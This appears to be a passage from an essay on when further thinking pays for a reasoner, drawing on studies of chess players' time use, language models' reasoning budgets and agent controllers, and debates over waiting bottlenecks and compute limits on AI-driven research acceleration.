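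Now suppose the buyer can work through the records in a second. If the seller doesn't know this, the buyer pays 60 only for a good machine and gains 30 on average. If the seller knows, 60 is no longer acceptable, because the buyer would take only the good machines. The price rises to perhaps 110, the bad machines go unsold, and the buyer gains 10 half the time, or 5 on average. Being known to think fast halves the buyer's original gain. The buyer would do better to give up the ability publicly, if the seller could be sure it was gone.

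### Hypotheses the reasoner has not thought of

The value of a computation is an average over the results the reasoner can foresee, so it leaves out any idea the reasoner has never had.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a small version of this problem in *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* They give a learner 16 numbered positions, each labelled 0 or 1, and score its predictions of the next label. Random noise flips 8% of the labels. Under the familiar rules, every position from some threshold upward is labelled 1. When a few labels near the top come out as 0, the learner can ignore them, note them as exceptions, wait for more data, or accept a penalty to start considering a richer family of rules in which the 1s also end at some point.

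The researchers computed the best choice exactly, and it depends on which position comes next as well as on the evidence so far. In one history, a threshold at position 4 fits everything except two labels at position 15. The richer family of rules is then 71% probable and an exception 21%, and the learner has not yet seen the label at position 16. If position 16 comes next, the learner should usually wait, because the two explanations predict different labels there. If position 2 comes next, both predict the same label, so the learner would gain no information by waiting and should take on the richer family at once.

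Paying beats noting exceptions when

n · g · H > c_E − c_p

Here n is the number of positions that the new rule would get right and the noted exceptions wouldn't cover, g is the expected loss per round for each of them, H is the number of rounds left, and c_E and c_p are the penalties for adopting the richer family and for noting an exception. Unless c_E is very small, the richer family becomes the more probable explanation well before it is worth adopting.

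Language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters did badly at this. Their predictions had moved toward the richer rule at 53% to 65% of the points where buying was best, yet ten of the thirteen models never chose to buy at any of those points. When the prompt included the gain from buying, eleven models responded to it but ignored the price and the number of rounds left. Three models that could reason before answering weighed the gain, the price and the rounds left roughly as the optimal policy does. When they had to estimate the gain from the history alone, only one of them finished its reasoning, and it failed to estimate the gain. Larger models may do better, though one test at 32 billion parameters found the same failure to use the history.

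Li and colleagues gave the optimal policy a complete list of the richer rules and how often they occur, so it can calculate the value of adding them. No scientist has such a list. An astronomer in 1880 who wondered whether to look beyond Newton's theory had no list of alternatives that included curved spacetime.

That astronomer could still learn that something was wrong. Li and colleagues describe a test that needs no alternative theory. It compares the best familiar rule with a crude predictor that only counts the labels it has seen at each position. If one of the familiar rules is correct, there is at most a 1% chance that the crude predictor will ever make the data 100 times more probable than the best familiar rule does. A policy that used only counts of repeated and unrepeated misfits also responded to price and remaining time almost exactly as it should, but this was in a world where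 the payoff from a new rule follows a fixed pattern.

Outside such a world, a reasoner learns much less from a misfit about what a new idea would be worth. Astronomers explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by adding a planet and keeping Newton's law, which led them to Neptune in 1846. The same approach failed for Mercury's orbit. Nobody could have worked out beforehand which misfit would justify years of thought about the nature of gravity. A mind that calculates that further thinking is worth almost nothing may be right about the hypotheses it already has but badly underestimate the value of looking for new ones.

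### How chess players spend their time

Online chess is a good place to test whether people can make these forecasts, because a clock records how long each move takes and a strong program can evaluate the move. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues, 2025) analysed over 12 million games. For each position, the researchers measured how much the move chosen by the program Stockfish improved when it searched 15 half-moves ahead instead of one. Players took longer over positions where deeper search helped more, and the relationship was closer for stronger players. It was closer still when the researchers counted only the information a player had when choosing.

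This shows that players respond to the value of thinking, but they might still think too long or too little overall. Howard (2021), in *A Check for Rational Inattention*, a working paper in economics, tested the stricter condition that the last second spent on a move adds as much to the chance of winning, through a better move, as it takes away by leaving less time for later moves. Howard compared similar positions under different time limits, using about 25 million moves from games in which each player had between 15 seconds and 15 minutes in total.

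Extra time had diminishing returns. The average move took 30 times as long in the 15-minute games as in the 15-second games, but still lost half as much by Stockfish's evaluation. For the strongest players, Howard could not detect a difference between the gain and the loss at any time limit. This doesn't prove there was no difference, but with so many moves, a large one would probably have shown up.

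Weaker players who were short of time thought too long. When a player's time runs low, the website beeps and changes the colour of the clock. After this signal, players moved faster and made larger mistakes on average, and weaker players reacted most. They seem to have had a fair idea of how to find a good move but a poor idea of how much each second mattered, since the signal changed their behaviour.

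Strong players probably don't calculate the value of each second. They have practised on thousands of games with a known clock and a clear result, much as Callaway and colleagues' program practised on a million problems.

People also seem to have a signal for whether to keep searching their memory. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (Oh and Gobet, 2025), a theoretical paper with no experiments, describes a model of recall in which people use a "feeling of knowing" to decide whether to keep searching for a name or give up. A language model with a reliable signal like this would not have used thousands of tokens on a fact it couldn't recall.

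### How AI models spend theirs

People and models seem to differ in when they give up. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, compared people with six AI models on the same reasoning tasks. The models reasoned longer on puzzles that took people longer. But on any given ARC-type visual puzzle, people spent about 27% longer on successful attempts than on failed ones, while the models tended to reason longer on failed attempts. Results were similar on a test of intuitive reasoning. They were mixed on a test of relational reasoning, where each model made only five to eight errors.

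If a reasoner stops as soon as it finds a convincing answer, its failures will be longer than its successes even if each extra step was worth taking, so long failures alone don't show bad judgement. People's failures may be short partly because they get bored. Wang's data can't separate these causes. Each model also gave only one answer per puzzle, so the comparison is between different models rather than repeated attempts by one.

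An exam with a shared time limit is a more direct test, because time spent on a hopeless question leaves less for the others. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, gave seven models sets of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions with stated point values and a single budget of reasoning tokens for the whole set. The models could answer in any order and skip any question. They mostly worked in the order given and used fewer tokens on later questions, and the point values had almost no effect on how they divided the tokens. With 20 questions, the five models that the researchers ran themselves worked seriously on only 40% of them.

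Fan and colleagues also gave each model every question separately, with a large budget. In the 10-question exams, about a third of the reasoning tokens went to questions that the same model had failed even in this separate test. In the 20-question exams, splitting the budget equally among the questions would have raised every model's score, by 5 points on average. Some of that difference may arise because having many questions in one prompt confuses the models. Telling the models to plan the budget made them spread their effort more evenly but did not direct it to the more valuable questions.

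Models may already contain the information they need to stop earlier. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, found that in over half of their samples, models went on reasoning after they had reached the right answer. Some of that was presumably checking, which is reasonable when a model can't be sure its answer is right. They then had a small model keep four partial chains of reasoning going at once, always those to which it assigned the highest average probability. On 100 mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 84% to 92%, and the chosen chain used 2,213 thinking tokens instead of 3,126.

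Four chains of that length take nearly three times as much computing as one ordinary chain, so the saving is smaller than it looks. The result suggests that the model gives relatively high probability to short, sound reasoning that ordinary sampling often misses. It is weaker evidence that the model can detect when to stop, since choosing the most probable chains might improve the reasoning itself.

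Researchers can also put the stopping rule in a separate program. Wen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *MetaCtrl*, trained a small controller that reads a model's reasoning at paragraph breaks and directs it to continue, be brief, skip ahead or finish. Training rewarded correct answers, more so when the reasoning was shorter. With the 7-billion-parameter model used in training, average accuracy rose by 4.7 percentage points and the model wrote 53% less. The controller also worked with models it had not been trained on. With one of 32 billion parameters, the text was 46% shorter and accuracy stayed about the same. Like Callaway and colleagues' stopping rule, this one is learned, but it applies to reasoning in ordinary language, where nobody can compute the optimal policy for comparison.

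On longer tasks, a reasoner more often has to decide what to do next than whether to stop. In *Thinking Before Thinking*, Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) built an agent in which a controller repeatedly reviews the work so far, lists possible next steps, judges which is worth the resources it would use, and assigns it to other copies of the model. The controller's calls count against the same budget as the work. They compared this agent with a direct agent that had the same workers but chose each step in a single call.

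One test asked the agents to rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy they could run but not read. With budgets of 400 and 1,200 calls, the scores were:

| Model | Agent | 400 calls | 1,200 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Explicit metareasoning | 64.1% | 71.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | Direct control | about 64% | 63.7% |
| Opus 4.8 | Explicit metareasoning | 56.6% | 67.2% |
| Opus 4.8 | Direct control | 62.7% | 65.3% |

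At the larger budget, GPT-5.5 under direct control stopped after using only 18% of its calls. So the same kind of system that wastes effort on hopeless exam questions can stop work on a long project while further work would still improve the result. At the smaller budget, the overhead of the extra control outweighed its benefit, as Horvitz and Breese's model would predict.

These agents could run programs and see the results, so some of their gains came from new observations. But Dahal and colleagues also ran three tests without outside tools, on proofs, visual puzzles and long chains of reasoning. With 100 calls, explicit metareasoning scored higher on these tests with all three models, by about four points on average. We can't tell from the experiment which part of the design helped, because the controller also kept short notes and a searchable memory, while the direct agent had to reread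 its whole history.

A reasoner that can't tell a good answer from a bad one can't tell whether more thinking has improved its answer, so the controller's judgement of the work matters too. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote proofs, the workers' confidence in their own proofs was higher for a correct proof than for a flawed one only 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The controller's review ranked the correct proof higher 88% of the time. The gap was smaller with GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, and GPT-5.5 showed almost none on one test.

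## What should a fast mind do once further thinking stops paying?

When no further computation is worth doing, a reasoner can act on the evidence it has or gather more. In the example of the safe option and the risky plan, unlimited simulation raises the expected payoff from 0.5 to the information ceiling of 0.625. Suppose the reasoner instead sends a scout to predict whether the plan will succeed, and the scout is right 75% of the time whether the plan would succeed or fail. Half the reports are favourable, and the plan then has a 75% chance of success, so the reasoner chooses it and expects 0.75. After an unfavourable report it takes the safe 0.5. The average is 0.625, so one unreliable report is worth as much as unlimited simulation. A scout who is right 90% of the time raises the payoff to 0.70, more than any amount of simulation can.

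| Evidence about the outcome | Payoff without simulation | Payoff with unlimited simulation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| Report that is right 75% of the time | 0.625 | 0.656 |
| Report that is right 90% of the time | 0.70 | 0.705 |
| Certain knowledge | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The gains from simulating and scouting overlap. A reasoner that has finished simulating gains only 0.031 from a scout who is right 75% of the time, because in half the cases it would ignore the scout's report. For instance, if it knows that the plan works 90% of the time, an unfavourable report still leaves a 75% chance of success.

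Simulation also shows when a report is worth buying. Suppose the 75% report costs 0.05. A reasoner that buys it without simulating averages 0.575. One that has learned the plan's success rate by simulation should buy the report only when the rate is between 0.35 and 0.65, which happens three times in ten, and it then averages 0.636. If it bought the report every time, it would average 0.606, less than it would with no report.

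### Choosing what to observe

A reasoner can rank thinking and observing together by expected net gain. *Before Agents Decide* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2026) applies this rule to AI agents, models that act through software tools.

Liu and colleagues distinguish three ways to improve one's evidence. An agent can acquire new evidence, for example by asking a question. It can transform the evidence it has, as people do when they draw a diagram. Or it can probe, which means acting to see what happens, such as wiring an unknown material into a circuit to find out whether it conducts. Acquiring and probing can get past the information ceiling, but transforming can't because it is a kind of computation.

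They also point out that the rule ranks only the available actions. An agent that can only search will never choose to run an experiment, however well it estimates the value of each action. A mind with time to spare should therefore also look for new ways to observe. Their position paper has no experiments, but this point follows directly from the rule.

AI models often imagine what an action would do when they could take it and see. *The Danger of Overthinking* (Cuadron, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied 4,018 attempts by 19 models to fix real software faults. The models could run the code at any time. Another model scored each attempt from 0 to 10 on how much it relied on internal reasoning instead of feedback. Models trained to reason at length scored nearly three times as high as the others, and higher scores were associated with fewer fixed faults. *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning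 in LLM-based Agent Scenarios* (2025) describes reasoning models that write out a series of future actions and imagine the results.

The correlation could arise because hard faults cause both long reasoning and failure. OpenAI's o1 also did better overall with more reasoning, fixing 21.0% of the faults at low effort for $400 and 29.1% at high effort for $1,400. But when Cuadron and colleagues made two low-effort attempts at each fault and kept the one that relied less on imagined results, o1 fixed 27.3% for $800. This is better evidence than the correlation because it compares attempts at the same fault. These models are now old, and newer ones may check more often.

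*Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) tries to correct the habit by giving an agent an explicit estimate of its uncertainty and having it weigh that against the cost of gathering more information. The paper reports that this approach gave better results for the money than the methods it was compared with.

### Each observation gives thought new value

The scout's report takes a moment to interpret, but the consequences of most observations take work to trace. Suppose a laboratory produces one result a day, and getting everything useful out of each takes 1,000 hours of human thought. A person who never slept would get through 24 of those hours before the next result arrived. A mind about 42 times faster would just keep up. A mind a million times faster would finish in 3.6 seconds and then wait almost a full day for the next result.

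In general, if a new result arrives every T hours and each repays D hours of thought, a mind with speed s can usefully do

min(s, D/T)

hours of thinking per clock hour. Beyond a speed of D/T, more speed adds no useful thought. It only makes the mind finish sooner.

Finishing sooner can still be worth a lot. Suppose a rival thinks 100 times faster than a person and sees the same result each morning as a faster mind. The rival needs ten hours to work out what the result means, and until then only the faster mind knows. The faster mind wins every day if the first to file a patent or buy a share takes the whole profit, but it gains nothing from finishing early if both must submit sealed bids in the evening.

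Control theory has a matching limit on what a mind can do to the world. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) states it as

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C)

The left side is the most a controller with a sensor can reduce the uncertainty about a system in one action. ΔH_open is the most a controller without a sensor can reduce it, and I(X;C) is the information the sensing controller has about the system's state.

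A dial that is equally likely to be at any of four positions has 2 bits of uncertainty. If the dial turns freely, a controller without a sensor can't reduce that uncertainty, however it turns the dial. With a sensor that shows which half the dial is in, the controller can cut the uncertainty to 1 bit. But if the dial has a stop at one end, three clicks toward the stop always leave it there, so the controller can remove both bits without a sensor.

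Over many actions, a controller benefits only from information it doesn't already have. *Thermodynamics of feedback controlled systems* (2008) shows that measurements which partly repeat one another reduce uncertainty by no more than independent ones would. Controlling a system that keeps generating uncertainty therefore requires a steady supply of new observations. *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control* (2026) derives the minimum supply from how fast the system's uncertainty grows without control. In the pinball example, each bounce multiplies the error by at least five, so a player needs at least 2.3 bits (log₂ 5) of new information per bounce to stop the uncertainty from growing.

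### Preparing for the next observation

Between observations, a mind can work on problems it expects to face. Horvitz (2001), in *Principles and applications of continual computation*, asked how a computer should spend its idle time when it doesn't know which problem will come next. To answer as quickly as possible on average, it should solve the most likely problem first, then the next most likely, however long each one takes. If problem A has a 60% chance of coming next and problem B a 40% chance, each second of advance work on A saves 0.6 seconds on average, and each second on B saves 0.4. If waiting for B's answer does twice as much harm per second as waiting for A's, B counts for 0.8 and should come first.

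Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on language models in *Sleep-time Compute*. They split mathematics problems into background facts and a question, and let a model write notes on the facts before it saw the question. With the notes, models needed about a fifth as much computation after the question arrived to reach the same accuracy, though o1 gained little. When ten questions shared the same facts, the average cost per question fell by a factor of 2.5, assuming that computing while a user waits costs ten times as much as computing in advance. The notes helped more when the question was easier to predict from the facts. On the simpler problems, models with the largest computing budgets did slightly better without the notes, perhaps because the notes contained irrelevant material.

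Predictability matters even more for a mind that tries to prepare for everything. Suppose the next observation will carry 20 bits, so it has about a million possible values, and working out the response to each takes one subjective minute. At a million times human speed, the mind can prepare every response in about one clock minute. For a 40-bit observation, it would need about two years. A photograph holds millions of bits, so even a very fast mind can prepare only for the kinds of photograph it expects.

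Once preparation is no longer worthwhile either, the best remaining choice may be to stop computing until something new arrives, because computing uses energy that costs money even when delay does no harm.

### The arithmetic of waiting

Waiting limits how much faster a whole project can go. If waiting takes up a fraction f of the project and a mind does the rest s times faster, the project speeds up by

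1 / ( f + (1 − f)/s )

which can never exceed 1/f. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* illustrates this with a three-hour shopping trip, two hours of which go on riding a horse to the shop and back. A car ten times faster cuts the trip to 1.2 hours, which is 2.5 times faster overall. No vehicle could make the trip more than three times faster.

| Share of the project spent waiting | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Thinking 1,000,000 times faster |
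|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 500 | 999 |

If waiting takes up 10% of a project's original duration, increasing the speed-up in thinking from a thousand-fold to a million-fold makes the project less than 1% faster. Cutting the waiting to 5% would make it almost twice as fast. A fast mind should therefore use its thinking to reduce the waiting.

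### When thinking needs another input

Economists use a more flexible version of this limit, in which thinking can partly replace the other input. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies it to AI research. The question is whether AI systems that do the research themselves could keep speeding it up without more computer hardware. Let L be the amount of thinking that goes into the research and K the computing available for experiments. The pace of progress is

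Y = [ αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ ]^(1/ρ)

where α is the weight on computing, here one half, and ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. With K fixed at 1 and ρ below zero, the pace approaches a limit of 2^(−1/ρ) as thinking grows without end. At ρ = −1, the formula is the waiting formula with half the project spent waiting.

| ρ | 10 times the thinking | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Limit |
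|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | none |

A small change in ρ makes little difference when thinking increases tenfold but a very large one when it increases a million-fold. The research group Epoch AI used ρ = −0.4, an estimate for American factories, to argue that limited computing would soon stop such an acceleration.

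Forethought doubts that the factory estimates apply. The estimates come from data in which the ratio of labour to equipment varied only about twofold, but the argument extends them across many factors of ten. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them faster or more capable. Estimates over longer periods give a ρ closer to zero, perhaps because firms reorganise to use whatever is plentiful. These objections make the low limits less certain but don't show that the true limit is high.

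Forethought's strongest objection is that K doesn't stay fixed. Progress needs experiments, and better algorithms let researchers run more of them on the same machines. A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest models count. Forethought replies that progress didn't slow over the past decade, even though the world could run fewer and fewer of those experiments because the largest models grew faster than the total supply of computing. Forethought guesses that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, and puts the chance of a 100,000-fold gain in effective training computing within a year, without new hardware, at 10–40%.

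*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* compares three imaginary companies with the same total computing. The first has 800 researchers and a week, the second has 4,000 researchers and a year, and the third has 200,000 excellent researchers and 50 years. The essay argues that if the first would achieve far less than the second, the third should achieve far more than the second, unless today's researchers happen to work at a special speed beyond which extra thinking stops helping. Its best guess is a speed-up of about 20 times.

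Even when returns diminish smoothly, having less thinking slows a company more than having more thinking speeds it up. Counting only researcher-years, the first company has about 1/250 of the second's thinking, and the third has 2,500 times as much as the second. Under the formula with ρ = −0.2, the first is about 33 times slower than the second, while the third is only about 12 times faster. A critic in the comments adds that some ideas can't be tested with little compute, because small models are too weak to show whether the ideas work.

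### Replacing tests with thought

The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* accepts that a fast mind must sometimes wait, but argues that thought can remove much of the waiting. In a made-up example, researchers have 64 equally likely explanations for a disease. They need four years of thinking and six yes-or-no tests, each of which takes a year and rules out half of the remaining explanations, so the project takes ten years. A mind that thinks almost instantly but changes nothing about the tests would take about six years.

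| What the mind does | Testing time | Why it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Uses old records to rule out 48 explanations | 4 years | Gets closer to the existing ceiling |
| Runs all six tests at once | 1 year | Raises the ceiling sooner |
| Finds an equally reliable test that takes a month | 6 months | Raises the ceiling sooner |
| Designs a treatment that works under all 64 | None | Lowers the need for information |

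Using old records works only as long as the records still contain something unused. Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, measured this exchange in programs that learn to control simulated robots by trial. They varied σ, the number of times a program updates itself per observation, and found that the number of observations it needed to reach a given skill followed

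D(σ) = D_min + (β/σ)^α

where β and α are constants fitted to each task. More computation reduces the second term but not D_min. If D_min were 100,000 observations, for example, a program that needed 500,000 with little computation could never get below a fifth of that. The researchers put D_min into the formula because they expected a minimum, so its exact size is less certain than the general shape. The formula did predict the data needed at higher values of σ than those they had fitted.

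The mind can run all six tests at once if it can list the explanations beforehand. It numbers them from 0 to 63 in binary, and each test determines one digit of the correct explanation's number. This doesn't work when the mind needs the result of one test to think of the next, which is common in research. The supplement also suggests combining many tests in one complicated experiment. The data would be hard to untangle, but that is a worthwhile trade for a mind with plenty of time to think. Engineers already do something similar with space probes, because missions are rare and expensive. They pack in as many instruments as they can and make the equipment flexible enough to run experiments that nobody has thought of yet.

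Many quick, unreliable tests can also replace a slow, reliable one. If nine independent tests are each right 75% of the time, their majority verdict is right 95% of the time. But if all nine use mice, and mice differ from people in the relevant way, they will all be wrong together.

The supplement's boldest suggestion is to build faster laboratories, such as a bacterium that makes every drug a researcher wants to try and takes instructions by radio. Nobody has built one, and developing it would also take experiments. The Human Genome Project shows more clearly that better tools can remove a bottleneck. It finished two years ahead of its fifteen-year schedule and did most of the mapping in its last two years, with better methods and equipment, but by then it had been running for over a decade.

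When several explanations remain, a mind can build a design that works under all of them, without first finding out which is right. The supplement's example is the clocks on GPS satellites, for which engineers allowed for Einstein's theory being either right or wrong. On the 1977 test satellite, they could switch a correction on from the ground, and they did so after watching the clock run without it for about three weeks. The design let them launch before making that observation. This approach is easy with two possibilities and gets harder as the number grows. It also fails if the true explanation isn't one the design covers. If a mind builds for its ten best guesses and they cover 80% of the probability, the device fails one time in five.

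### Amodei's limits on the returns to intelligence

In the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, compares intelligence to an air force's pilots. Hiring more pilots doesn't help once there are no planes left to fly. He lists five things that could limit the value of more intelligence in the same way.

Faster thinking doesn't speed up the outside world, where cells and animals still take time to grow. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where researchers have many theories but too few results to choose between them. Some systems are chaotic. Laws, habits and the duty not to harm people slow work down. Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light. The supplement's methods mainly address slow processes and missing data. A faster test doesn't make a chaotic system more predictable, and a mind that respects the law still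 needs a patient's consent, whatever experiment it designs.

Amodei expects these limits to matter most at first and less over time, as AI systems find ways around them. He thinks many AI systems, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner and 10 to 100 times faster than a person, might make 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in five to ten years. By the waiting formula, this tenfold speed-up would be possible only if unavoidable waiting takes up no more than about a tenth of today's research time.

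Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years but very sceptical of 100 years in one, though both are speed-ups of about a hundredfold. These views are consistent because many projects can run side by side, but experiments that build on one another have to run in order. If the longest chain of such experiments takes five years, enough researchers could finish a thousand chains of that length in five years, but none in one year.

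CRISPR, the gene-editing method, is the main evidence that biology has room for this. Biologists had known about the bacterial system behind it since the 1980s, but it took about 25 years to turn it into a general tool. Hindsight makes such connections look easier than they were, though, and failed ideas leave no similar record. Amodei's point about drug trials is firmer. Trials are slow largely because most new drugs help only a little, and showing a small benefit takes many patients. The number of patients needed falls with the square of the benefit, so a drug that works ten times as well needs about a hundredth as many. If thinking leads to a better drug, it also shortens the trial.

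### Missing evidence in security decisions

Brenner (2026) argues in *Myth of the AI Oracle*, an article in the national-security publication Lawfare, that AI won't end surprises in intelligence work, partly because the crucial data are often missing. In 1962, a political dispute kept American U-2 spy planes from flying over Cuba for 38 days. Without photographs, CIA analysts wrongly concluded that the Soviet Union had not put offensive missiles there, reasoning that the Soviets had never done anything like that.

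No amount of reasoning could have replaced those photographs, but better reasoning might have shown that they were worth getting. If the analysts had put the chance of missiles at only 5%, and a surprise would have been 100 times as bad as the downsides of a flight, then the expected benefit of a flight that prevented the surprise was five times its downsides.

In two of Brenner's other examples, people failed to use evidence or methods they already had. In 1973, Israel's head of military intelligence was certain that Egypt would not cross the Suez Canal, despite ample evidence that it was about to. In 1941, senior American officers refused to run a war game of an attack on Pearl Harbor because they thought such an attack too unlikely. Brenner says AI can't solve problems of this kind. But a mind that can run a war game with almost no effort has little reason to skip one, although people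 might still ignore its conclusions.

Brenner's comparison with weather forecasting is harder to answer. Acting on a forecast doesn't change the weather, but governments watch one another and change their plans in response. An opponent may also plant false evidence. Even a prediction reasoned perfectly from yesterday's reports can be out of date by the time anyone acts on it, and only new observations will show that the opponent has changed course.
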